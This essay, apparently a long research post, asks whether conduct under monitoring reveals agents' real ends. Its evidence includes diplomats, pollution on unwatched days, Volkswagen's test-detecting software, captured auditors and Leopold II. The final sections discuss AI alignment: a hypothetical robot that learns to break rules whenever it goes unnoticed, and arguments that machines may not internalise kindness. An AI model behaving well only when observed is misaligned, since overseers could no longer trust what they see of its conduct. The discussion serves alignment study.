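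In late 2002 the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from offenders' cars, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%, enough to cut a rate of 250 a year to about 5. Someone who saw only the later years would have found nearly every delegation well behaved and learned little about how they differed.

For five years, some delegations had no unpaid tickets even though the city could do nothing to them, which is hard to reconcile with Glaucon's claim that everyone with the ring would act alike. Cynics can still point out that most of the bad parking stopped as soon as it was penalized.

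These diplomats' clean records do not prove that they had good ends. A foreign ministry can discipline a diplomat who embarrasses it, and some ministries probably cared more about this than others. A diplomat may also obey parking rules from habit, without thinking about the people whose driveways he might block. Still, the diplomats brought their habits and upbringing to New York, where they did not face the city's penalties, so at least part of what kept them honest did not depend on local enforcement.

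### Power over other people's money

Power, like immunity, can protect a person from punishment, but it also lets him decide what happens to others. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders, with complete control over their own and their followers' earnings. Leaders could choose options that benefited the group, or antisocial options that raised their own earnings and reduced the group's total. The experimenters varied the number of followers and how much discretion the leader had.

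In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers or more discretion. The second study followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on a measure of honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but power still worsened their behavior as the game went on. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone behaved worst, though this result comes from one fairly small sample.

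DeCelles and colleagues (2012) reported that the effect of power on people depends on their *moral identity*, which is how central being caring, fair or honest is to their self-image. In a survey of working adults, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly if they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers then asked students to write about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day, and let them take up to ten points from a shared pool. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5.

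Writing an essay about feeling powerful is a poor substitute for having power, because both groups of students had the same actual control over the pool. The leaders in Bendahan's games controlled real money, so their behaviour should be stronger evidence. But they controlled only small sums for a short time, and experimenters recorded every choice.

### Does power reveal, change or select?

Three hypotheses could explain why powerful people often behave worse than others. Power may *reveal* ends that people already had, by removing the constraints that hid them. It may *change* their ends, for instance if a leader who keeps taking money comes to believe that he deserves it. Or it may *select*, if people who want power for bad reasons are more likely to get it. An observer who sees only that rulers behave worse than the ruled cannot tell which is true, but the hypotheses make different predictions:

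| Test | Power reveals ends | Power changes ends | Power selects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give power to people at random | Conduct shifts at once, in line with their earlier ends | Conduct keeps shifting the longer they hold it | No shift |
| Take the power away and retest them in secret | Same as before they had power | Different from before | Same as before |
| Give equal power to seekers and non-seekers | Similar conduct | Similar conduct | Seekers behave worse |

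Bendahan and colleagues assigned power themselves, so selection cannot explain their results. The moral identity result and the link between honesty and early conduct both fit the idea that power reveals people's ends. The later decline among honest leaders looks more like a change in their ends. But they may have needed several rounds to learn how much they could take, in which case their conduct would have drifted even if their ends had not changed. To find out, an experimenter could have people play a secret dictator game, give a random half of them power over others for some months, then remove it and repeat the game. If the former leaders had become less generous than the rest, power would have changed them.

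The parking tickets also cannot show whether immunity revealed the diplomats' character or changed it. Enforcement would restrain a diplomat who had become inconsiderate after years of immunity just as well as one who had always been inconsiderate.

Dishonest people seem more drawn to government jobs in some countries than in others. Hanna and Wang (2017) asked students in Bangalore to roll a die in private and report the results for money. Students who reported suspiciously high totals were more likely to want government jobs. In a similar test in Denmark, Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that dishonest students preferred the private sector, where pay was better. A likely explanation is that dishonest people go where dishonesty or ambition pays best, which in India might mean public office. Both studies relied on students' stated career plans, and few of these students will ever hold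 much power. The studies therefore show how selection might work, but they don't measure how strongly it affects the people at the top.

All three hypotheses can be partly true, but they call for different responses. A society could rule out selection by appointing leaders at random, but it would still have to worry about the other two. If power mostly reveals what people were already like, testing candidates in private before appointing them would help. If it mostly changes people, even a candidate who passed every test might need to leave office after a few years.

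### Would secure power improve people?

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an online essay about a future ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI, argues that power has corrupted people because the powerful have never been safe. Past rulers had rivals who might kill them, advisers who flattered them and subjects whose labour they needed. They often did terrible things out of fear, greed or ignorance. The essay predicts that a ruler who could not lose power, and who could get the truth by asking for it, would have none of these reasons to do harm. He would therefore behave better and, over decades of reflection, become a better person.

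Part of the argument is about cost. Suppose a person gives another's welfare a weight *w* compared with his own, and helps whenever

*w* × benefit to the other > cost to himself.

Someone with a weight of 0.01 will not give up £1 unless it does at least £100 worth of good. He may look indifferent to his neighbours, but he will help them when he has to give up almost nothing. The secret dictator games cannot rule out such people, because each dollar that a dictator gave away put only one dollar in the stranger's envelope. A dictator who kept everything probably has a *w* below 1, but it could be 0.01 or zero.

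Experiments give some support to the claim about fear. Insecurity does seem to cause some of the misconduct that people blame on power. Maner and Mead (2010) found that leaders with a strong desire to dominate withheld useful information from their groups and sidelined skilled members, but only when the leaders' position was at risk. Fast and Chen (2009) found that people in power were more aggressive when they felt incompetent, and that boosting their self-esteem removed the effect.

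The same inequality shows two cases where the argument can fail. If *w* is exactly zero, a person won't help others however easy helping becomes, and if it is negative, as in a sadist, the power that makes helping easy also makes cruelty easy. The essay acknowledges this second danger and puts the risk of a truly horrible person at 1% to 10% for those most likely to gain such control, though it describes its guesses as unreliable. It also accepts that such a ruler's treatment of others would depend entirely on his preferences. Like Hume's weaker creatures, his subjects would have only his kindness to protect them.

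Treating people well would sometimes still require a ruler to give up something, because a ruler might want what conflicts directly with other people's welfare, such as their obedience or admiration. And security did not make everyone behave better in the cases people have observed. No rival threatened the New York diplomats over their parking, and parking legally would have required only money and a short walk, yet many of them parked illegally week after week. Nobody could depose the leaders in Bendahan's games, and honest ones still behaved worse over time. These powers are small compared with the one in the essay, which no human has ever held, and someone who parks illegally might not do anything worse. But these cases show that removing fear also removes a reason to behave well, and it is hard to identify the people who needed that reason until it is gone.

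## What institutions do when checks are weak

Many of the most capable agents people deal with are companies, hospitals and governments. People often say that an organisation "cares" about its customers or patients, but this could mean several things.

### The ends of an institution

A hospital might be chartered to heal the sick. Its nurses may mostly want to help patients, while its managers may want promotion. If insurers pay for each operation, the departments that operate most will bring in the most money and hire the most staff, so the hospital may drift towards unnecessary surgery without anyone intending it. These incentives can matter more than the charter or the nurses' motives for predicting what the hospital will do, and they can change even if the charter and the motives don't.

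An institution's good conduct is also weaker evidence about its members' ends than one person's good conduct is about his own. The shopkeeper who found a banknote decided alone what to do with it. In a company, an accountant and a compliance officer might review the same decision. If they blocked nearly all thefts, the company would return the money almost as often when an indifferent employee found it as when a good one did. The compliance officer's conduct would also be little evidence about her own ends, since the company pays her to block thefts.

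Bad conduct is hard to interpret for similar reasons. A few people can commit a fraud in the name of thousands who know nothing about it. Competition can also drive out firms whose owners refuse to cut corners, so the survivors may behave badly even if most people who start firms are honest. But an observer can still learn how much an institution's conduct depends on checks by comparing how it behaves when they are stronger and when they are weaker.

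### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires every county to keep the particles in its air below certain limits. Measuring particles is expensive, so many monitoring sites run only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

Zou studied 1,193 air monitoring sites that did not measure every day. Between 2001 and 2013, the air near them held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap near sites that measured every day. When a site closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the dates when the site would have been measuring.

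The response was larger when more was at stake. The gap was over 7% in counties where the previous month's fine-particle level had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap where the level had been far below it.

Factories could not easily have coordinated this among themselves. Zou suspects that local governments played a part, because the EPA judges whole counties and can block their highway projects if the air stays dirty. Cities can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to start one on a monitored day. The warnings are meant to protect people's health, which dirty air harms just as much on unmonitored days.

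Most pollution control did not depend on the monitoring schedule, but it may well have depended on other checks, such as the permits that factories had to comply with every day of the week. The satellites also picked up all the particles in the air, including those from sources that nobody could turn off for a day. The measurements therefore don't show that polluters kept up more than 98% of their good conduct when nobody was measuring.

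Some local authorities may have interfered with pollution measurements. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked strategic.

### When inspectors stay at home

A federal government shutdown kept nearly 600 EPA pollution inspectors at home from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown*, compared the air around more than 200 coal-fired power plants during the shutdown with the air on the same dates in the previous five years. Within three kilometres of the plants, particle pollution was 15% to 20% higher, and it fell back when the inspectors returned.

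Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not increase. Sensors in the plants' chimneys measure these gases continuously and kept working through the shutdown. Checks on particles, however, rely on site visits and samples collected by hand. Plants trap particles with electrical equipment that costs money to run, so managers could save money by turning it down. Zhang and colleagues also examined the weather, the demand for electricity, the choice of boilers and the type of coal, and none of these explained the rise in particles.

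This comparison isolates the effect of inspection unusually well, because the same managers ran the same plants in the same weeks, and only the pollutant that inspectors had stopped checking increased. The managers knew that the inspectors would come back, so a permanent withdrawal might have a larger effect.

Enforcement has since weakened for longer. EDGI's *Making America Polluted Again* found that in 2025, 14 of 24 measures of EPA enforcement were at their weakest or second weakest since 2005. There is less evidence about how firms have responded. The environmental group NRDC reports in *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump's Free Pass to Pollute* that sulphur dioxide emissions from American coal plants rose by 18% in 2025. Emissions per unit of electricity rose by only about 7%, so more than half of the increase came from the plants generating more electricity. The government was also loosening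 the standards, so some of the remaining increase may have been legal.

In Resources' *Pumping Up Pollution during Government Shutdowns, with Neha Khanna and Ruohao Zhang*, Khanna said she suspected that plants would have an incentive to pollute more if they were confident that monitoring had become less strict, but the team had not studied this directly.

Over a longer period, American air pollution fell even as the EPA took fewer enforcement actions. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025) attributes some of the drop in pollution to factories moving to China and to fracking, which led many coal plants to close. It also credits air pollution laws, and argues that EPA enforcement is only one reason firms obey them. Other reasons could include state regulators, lawsuits, equipment a firm has already paid for, and managers' belief that they ought to obey the law.

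### Volkswagen

The gap between observed and unobserved conduct was far larger at Volkswagen. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to two of its diesel models and drove them on ordinary American roads. Both had met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. A third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit.

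Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software could recognise an official test and turn the emission controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. The software cost almost nothing to run and responded to every test automatically, whereas a city that wants cleaner air on a monitored day has to get thousands of people to change their plans.

Volkswagen had about 600,000 employees, and most of them could not have known about the software that cheated on emissions tests. According to American prosecutors, engineers turned to it when they realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the American limits and attract enough customers. They could have done this without wanting dirtier air, because cheating was the only way they had found to produce a car that would pass the test and sell.

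### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Checks can also fail because the people who carry them out depend on the people they are checking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that are likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and the fee is often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved half of 473 plants to a system that required each plant to use a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

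The engineers also visited some plants that had stayed under the old system. Their measurements of particles from boiler chimneys looked very different from the auditors' reports:

| Particle reading, old system | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

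The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from independent pay alone.

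Under the old system, about 56% of the independent readings across all pollutants were within the legal limits, although a plant could probably have obtained a clean report even if it exceeded them. This compliance was not purely voluntary, because the regulator had inspected nearly 80% of the plants in the year before the study and had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) describes a similar problem in China, where cities gave contracts to the firms that ran their pollution monitors. A reform affected this practice in cities whose officials could still be promoted, but not in those whose officials were 58 or older and had less to gain from a good record.

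A better check can make an institution look worse. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* (Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton, 2026) found that a programme of this kind reduced pollution discharges but increased reported violations. Someone who judged the plants by their records alone would have thought their conduct had got worse.

### Hospitals during inspections

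The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, inspects them without warning. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients who arrived during an inspection were less likely to die. The study used records from 1,984 hospitals and compared each inspection with the three weeks before and after it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*.

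Healthcare Dive reports that 7.21% of patients died within 30 days of admission in ordinary weeks and 7.03% in inspection weeks, or 18 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. Adjusting for other differences reduced that drop to 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small.

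The improvement did not seem to come from anything that inspectors specifically look for, such as infections caught in hospital. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller reports that the researchers thought staff might have been more vigilant. A doctor who very much wants her patients to live may still concentrate harder when someone is watching, and may be unable to keep that up all year. Behaving better under observation therefore does not always mean that someone is indifferent to good ends.

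Nearly all the care that kept patients alive continued in weeks without inspectors. Colleagues could still see doctors' work and patients could still sue them, so the study does not show what doctors would do with no checks at all.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, under a constitution and alongside an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, in central Africa, where no parliament could overrule him. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats this as close to a natural experiment because the same man ruled both countries at the same time.

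One theory is that rulers mainly want to stay in power and control money, so their conduct depends on how many people's support they need. Suppose a ruler has £10 million to spend on pleasing his supporters, and that spending it on roads would be worth £50 to each inhabitant. If he needs only 100 supporters, he can give them £100,000 each, so he has no reason to build the roads. If he needs a million, he can give them only £10 each, and they would rather have the roads. Roads become the better choice once he needs more than 200,000 supporters, because each one's share of the money would then be less than £50, but his aims are the same in either case.

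In Belgium, Leopold backed a large programme of public works in 1886 and a law in 1889 that banned employing children under twelve. In the Congo, his agents forced people to collect rubber. When deliveries fell short, they took hostages, burned villages, and mutilated and killed people. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the Congo came closer to showing the real Leopold, because he could choose how to rule there.

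A weakness in the Belgian half of this explanation is that only 137,000 of nearly six million people could vote at the start of Leopold's reign, and the working children whom the 1889 law protected were not among those voters. Strikes and riots had broken out in 1886, so fear of unrest may have mattered more than the need for votes.

Alternatively, Leopold may have cared about Belgians for their own sake and given Africans no weight. Bueno de Mesquita tries to separate the effect of racism by comparing him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965. Mobutu was Congolese, but he also needed few supporters and also robbed and killed his subjects. The comparison shows that a ruler can behave this way without racism, but not that racism made no difference to Leopold, who may have had a good end that extended only to Belgians.

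The two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to measure the effect of a constitution. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, argues that historians have paid too much attention to Leopold's character. Slave raiding and war had already spread through much of the region. The new state had little money and few officials, demand for rubber was booming, and agents earned more when they delivered more. One soldier told a missionary that his superiors would kill him and his comrades if they failed to bring in rubber. Historians still dispute how many people died. Some think it was about half the population, while others stress that the early figures are unreliable and that epidemics caused many of the deaths.

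Leopold was still responsible for much of the system. In 1903 his government limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but Roes reports that officials in Brussels made clear that revenue should keep rising. Someone who judged Leopold by his record in Belgium would have been badly wrong about what he was willing to do, or at least to profit from, in the Congo.

In 1908 Belgium took over the Congo, and the Belgian parliament gained control of the colony's administration. The check changed while the place stayed the same, so the takeover is in some ways a better test than comparing the two countries. Belgium began to replace forced labour with money taxes, but Roes finds little evidence that 1908 was a turning point in practice. In some areas the rubber system had already collapsed, and in others forced collection continued. Bueno de Mesquita's theory can explain why the change was not greater.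 The Congolese could not vote in Belgian elections, so the politicians who now controlled the colony did not need their support.

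## Ends that began as means

Leopold behaved far worse where no parliament could overrule him, but some people behave well even when nobody could find out what they did. Nine households in Tilburg put a stranger's cash back in the post when they could have kept it. Someone can accept that constraints produce much good conduct and still think the debunking explanation leaves these people out. Over a lifetime or many generations, constraints may turn agents who cooperate for advantage into agents who care about others.

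An *internalised end* is one that an agent now pursues for its own sake, although the agent first adopted it as a means or evolution selected it because it was useful. If capable people have many such ends, constraints could explain how those people became good without showing that they aren't good.

### The cause of a motive and its content

Parental love is the clearest example. Natural selection favoured parents who looked after their children, because the children carried their genes. This explains why a father cares about his feverish daughter, but he sits up with her because he wants her to get well. He may never have heard of genes, and if a doctor told him that he would have more descendants by neglecting her and fathering two more children, he would be appalled. People also love adopted children.

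Biologists call an explanation of why a behavior evolved *ultimate* and an explanation of the psychology behind it *proximate*. *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, on people who risk their lives for others, draws this distinction for cooperation.

Constraints can explain the honesty of Kant's shopkeeper in two ways. He may give correct change today because he would lose customers by cheating. Or customers who counted their change may have kept him honest when he was young, until he came to dislike cheating anyone. If customers stopped counting, he would start to cheat in the first case but not in the second. The debunking argument depends on the first explanation, since the second implies that he has a good end.

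This doesn't make his honesty under constraint any better as evidence, because an indifferent shopkeeper would still have behaved almost as well. But his history may affect how likely he is to have good ends. Suppose new shopkeepers are equally likely to have good or indifferent ends, and each decade of honest trading leads a fifth of the indifferent ones to value honesty for its own sake. If none change in the other direction, 68% will have good ends after twenty years. An observer who knew this could reasonably trust an old shopkeeper more than a new one, even if customers had watched both shopkeepers so closely that their honesty revealed nothing about their ends.

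The cause of a motive can still be a clue to its scope. Parents love their own children much more than other people's, as the evolutionary explanation would predict. Kindness that arose because it brought help in return might similarly extend only to people who can return it. Such kindness would be real, but it would not protect Hume's weaker creatures.

### Why sincere feelings might pay

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping unrelated individuals if they are likely to return the help. Krasnow and Delton (2016) describe the theory that followed as an account of how animals should trade benefits over time, depending partly on how long the relationship will last. Trivers thought that emotions regulate much of this exchange in humans. Gratitude makes people want to repay a favour. Guilt leads someone who has cheated a friend to make amends, which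 can save a valuable friendship. But she wants to put things right with him, and may never think about the friendship's value to her.

Trivers also expected selection to favour people who could fake these feelings, and people who could spot the fakes. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), explained why the fakers might not win. Many valuable partnerships give one person a chance to cheat safely, so people look for partners who would not want to. If real feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to imitate, sincere people will find each other. They give up the gains from safe fraud, but they gain partnerships that a cheat would not be offered.

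Gauthier's argument depends on people being able to read one another's motives, and Frank gives a reason to think they can. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, students talked for half an hour, played a single prisoner's dilemma for money, and predicted what their partners would do. About a quarter of all players betrayed their partners, but more than half of those predicted to betray did so. The students could read each other to some extent, though far from perfectly. Frank did not expect fakers to die out, because checking people's sincerity takes effort. If nearly everyone were sincere, hardly anyone would bother to check, so a few fakers could do well.

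### Generosity under uncertainty

Neither theory obviously explains kindness to a stranger one will never meet again. *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* (Delton and Krasnow, 2014) illustrates why it might have evolved anyway. A tired traveller refuses to share a cab at an airport, then finds the next day that the man he turned away is interviewing him for a job. Sharing would have been a small inconvenience. People can rarely be sure that an encounter is a one-off, and wrongly treating a long relationship as a one-off is usually worse than the reverse.

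Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) modelled this reasoning in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*. In one version, the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, and half of all encounters are one-offs. When an agent concludes from the clues that an encounter is a one-off, she is right 84% of the time.

If she is right, helping costs her 1. If she is wrong and her partner is willing to cooperate, helping begins a relationship worth 2 a round. Suppose such relationships last ten rounds on average, so this one is worth 20. Refusing would gain her 3 at once and nothing afterwards, so helping is 17 better. If she is wrong and her partner is unwilling, helping again costs her 1. Partners in repeated encounters read similar clues, so suppose that 84% of them are willing. Her expected gain from helping is then

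0.84 × (−1) + 0.16 × (0.84 × 17 − 0.16 × 1) ≈ 1.4.

She does better by helping, even though she believes, probably correctly, that she will never see this person again. If repeated relationships last five rounds on average, her expected gain from helping is just above zero. If they last two, she loses about 0.73 by helping and should refuse.

Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The agents formed the most accurate beliefs they could, and each inherited a probability of helping when it believed an encounter was a one-off. This probability began near zero and rose to 87% when repeated relationships lasted five rounds on average, and to 96% when they lasted ten. With ten rounds, the probability of helping rose to 47% even when agents who believed an encounter was a one-off were wrong only 7% of the time.

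The simulated agents have only an inherited number and no feelings, so the model cannot show that evolution produced kindness. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection gave people motives to be generous even when they see nothing to gain. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, they call this psychology "anything but Machiavellian".

In a second set of simulations, the agents always defected if they believed an encounter was a one-off, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing it could evolve. They became so hard to convince that they cooperated in about 60% of real one-offs, while defecting in only 1% of repeated encounters. These agents have no good end. Their cooperation in one-offs is instrumental and rests on the mistaken belief that they will meet again. Delton and colleagues suspect that evolution changed both motives and beliefs, but their model does not show how much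 it changed each. If people's generosity comes mostly from the mistaken belief, someone who really understood that nobody would ever hold him to account would lose his reason to be generous.

The model has also drawn criticism as an account of evolution. Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, found that generosity did not evolve with a wider mix of strategies, and argued that people instead evolved a psychology for learning their group's norms. Delton and Krasnow replied that in those simulations defecting at the start was the better move even in a long relationship, so agents lost nothing by wrongly treating it as a one-off. Zimmermann and Efferson object that the model assumes too little about agents' psychology and too much about their behaviour, since agents cannot adjust as they learn how long a relationship will last. *Super-additive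 cooperation* reports that neither repeated encounters nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation by itself when people can choose how much to give. This dispute matters more for how people got good ends than for whether they have them, because a psychology for learning norms could also lead people to value those norms for their own sake.

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, model agents that can act on intuition or give up some payoff to stop and think. Agents acting on intuition behave the same way in one-off and repeated encounters, while agents that think can tell which kind they are in. When repeated encounters are common enough, evolution favours agents that cooperate by intuition but switch to defection when they think and discover that the encounter is a one-off. It never favours agents that become more cooperative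 by thinking.

Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that no altruist could survive in this model, because an altruist who recognised a one-off encounter would still cooperate and would lose out to those who did not. The generosity that remains in the model is a spillover from self-interest. They take it as established that many people are real altruists and conclude that the model must be wrong, but a debunker could instead accept the model and doubt that these people are real altruists.

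The model predicts that capable people, who think quickly and easily, will recognize more one-off interactions and defect in more of them. That fits Kanazawa and Fontaine's result, but not Lohse's, in which more reflective students gave more. Experiments that hurry people are also inconclusive. According to *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, several studies found that people cooperate more when they decide quickly, but some replications did not. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. If reflection does not reliably make people less generous, their generosity is probably more than a reflex they would drop once they noticed it did not benefit them.

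### Means that become ends within a lifetime

A person can also internalise an end without natural selection. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term *functional autonomy* to describe how a motive becomes independent of the purpose it first served. One of his examples was a good workman who still feels he has to do a job properly, even though his income no longer depends on it. Another was a former sailor who longs for the sea, though he may have first gone to sea only to earn a living and no longer needs the wages.

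Allport's examples do not show why the change happens. The workman may have come to value good work, or he may enjoy thinking of himself as better than his careless colleagues. Only in the first case has a means clearly become an end in itself.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests why minds might come to value a means for its own sake. A perfect planner would gain nothing by doing so, because it could use the means whenever it was useful and drop it otherwise. People plan much less well, especially when young. People born unable to feel pain, for example, are often careless about injuries even though they know the harm injuries will do. Wanting to avoid injury for its own sake protects people better than working out the consequences each time, and wanting to fit in may work the same way. Trying to fit in is sometimes a waste of effort, but people who had to calculate its benefits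 would often not bother.

This explanation is a reason to doubt that machines would do the same. If people internalise ends because they plan poorly, a better planner would have less need to. Byrnes himself does not expect the argument to apply to machines with general intelligence.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, proposes that one innate drive is behind much of this. He treats the brain as a system that learns from rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. We get one of these rewards, which he calls *Approval Reward*, when another person is paying attention to us and seems pleased. The brain generalises from these occasions to ones where we only imagine what our friends or heroes would think, so people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching.

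Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following the rules, and would break them when it could do so undetected. A child who learned only from his parents' praise would be different, according to Byrnes, because the child's own brain supplies the reward and can respond to what he is thinking, so he cannot escape it by acting in secret.

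Byrnes believes that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, and that societies depend on this. Any system of checks needs people to run it, and somebody has to stop them from taking bribes or conspiring. He argues that no arrangement of checks would hold if every judge, police officer and tax official were looking for a safe way to cheat. He points out that giving a deeply corrupt country a good constitution does not turn it into Switzerland. The 99% is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with the auditors in Gujarat, who often passed plants over the legal limit.

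On this theory, most people who behave well have some motive for it beyond present incentives, but it doesn't follow that clever machines would too. If an innate drive, rather than intelligence, makes people care about norms, a machine could have the intelligence without the drive. Byrnes says that his account can be read as "explaining away" the comfort people take from the fact that humans and today's language models rarely act like psychopaths. Language models learn by imitating people who have the drive, so they show some of the same behaviour.

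Approval Reward also falls short of a good end in one respect, because it would lead people to follow almost any norm that those around them admired. It would reward cruelty in a gang that admires cruelty. It could make the same official honest in one ministry and corrupt in another, and he might be proud of himself in both.

The main objection in the online discussion of the post concerns that flexibility. Byrnes uses the drive to explain why someone saves up for a car, since he feels proud of the plan long before he has the car. One reader complained that a concept this broad could explain almost anything, and saw no prediction that set it apart from rival theories. Another replied that psychologists already accept that people want social approval, and that the open question is how much it motivates them. That is true, but it does not supply a prediction. The theory fits both the honest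 Swedish diplomats and the dishonest Gujarati auditors if each group did what its colleagues approved of.

To test why people give in secret, an experimenter could tell some participants in a secret dictator game that people they admire think keeping the money is sensible. If Approval Reward explains most secret giving, these participants should give much less, even though the recipient's needs have not changed. If people give because they care about the recipient, hearing this should make little difference.

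Other readers doubted that the drive would make a machine safe. One said he had replaced the people whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose, and then began to feel proud of selfish acts. A machine might change its imagined audience more easily. Another pointed out that people care about approval only from those whose opinions matter to them. They do not care whether birds approve of their lunch, and a much more capable machine might care as little about people's approval. Byrnes shares some of these concerns and says he does not know whether the drive would work in a machine.

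### Two officials

Suppose a customs officer works for ten years under strict audits and takes no bribes. She then moves to a post with legal immunity and no audits, and she is still honest ten years later. Her conduct in the second post is much better evidence of good ends than her conduct in the first, and the clean records of some delegations in New York are similar evidence.

Her honesty might still be only a habit. But a habit of refusing envelopes of cash would not cover an importer's offer of a well-paid job for her nephew. If she recognises this offer as a bribe and refuses it, she probably values honesty as an end and is applying it to a new case. She could also refuse out of pride. To distinguish these motives, an observer would need a case where honesty did nothing for her self-image, such as correcting an old, innocent mistake that had cost a trader money and that nobody else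 would ever find.

A second officer with the same career refuses every bribe in his first years of immunity but takes most of them by the tenth year. One explanation is that he never valued honesty and needed several years to become sure that nobody was checking. Another is that he did value honesty but gradually stopped valuing it without audits and honest colleagues to support him.

A numerical example illustrates the second explanation, using the earlier measure of what honesty is worth to someone for its own sake. Suppose someone's honesty is worth £1,000 to him when he gains immunity and loses 15% of its value each year, and that importers regularly offer him £500. After four years his honesty is still worth about £522, so he refuses. After five it is worth about £444, so he accepts. Someone who secretly tested him in the third year would correctly conclude that he valued honesty for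 its own sake, but would be wrong to trust him in the sixth.

An end is final if the agent wants it for its own sake, however long he goes on wanting it. So honesty could have been a final end for the officer even if he needed his colleagues' approval to keep wanting it. A father's love for a son he never sees may fade over the years, but this does not show that he loved him only for the sake of the visits. Whether honesty was the officer's final end depends on whether he was honest in order to win his colleagues' approval, or whether their approval sustained his wish to be honest. If he was after approval, he would have cheated as soon as he could do so without losing it, whereas if he wanted to be honest, he would at first have refused even then.

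Internalised ends may well be fragile. Byrnes notes that Approval Reward gives people little reason to preserve their present values, since they are generally content to change if the people they admire would approve. An agent can therefore sincerely hold a good end and still become dangerous after some years without constraints. Anyone deciding how much power to give it needs to know what it wants now and what keeps it wanting that.

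### Would machines acquire such ends?

Some people hope that if developers reward an AI system for treating others well, it may come to value this for its own sake, as humans did through evolution and upbringing. They can point out that psychopaths have not taken over the human population, which suggests that really caring about others is a successful way to get on with them.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks this hope is mistaken. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children, but he argues that other traits could have served the same purpose. An agent could build a record of honest dealing, or make its reasoning easy for others to inspect, without caring about anyone. Even an agent that adopted some of its partners' ends would have to settle how far to adopt them, how long to be patient and how to guard against cheats.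 Humans settled these questions in ways that depended on their particular brains and history. A machine that settled them differently might not be kind in any sense we would recognise.

He offers empathy as an example, though only as a plausible guess. People may understand other minds with the same mental machinery they use for their own, so imagining someone else's pain is itself unpleasant. A machine built differently might understand that pain well without finding it unpleasant.

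Soares also expects reflection to magnify small differences. For example, a machine might be kind only to people it can see. A human who noticed this inconsistency in themselves might decide to care about distant people too, while the machine might decide to stop caring about nearby ones. Soares admits that each of his examples is unlikely in its details, but he argues that there are many ways for kindness to go wrong and few for it to develop as it did in humans.

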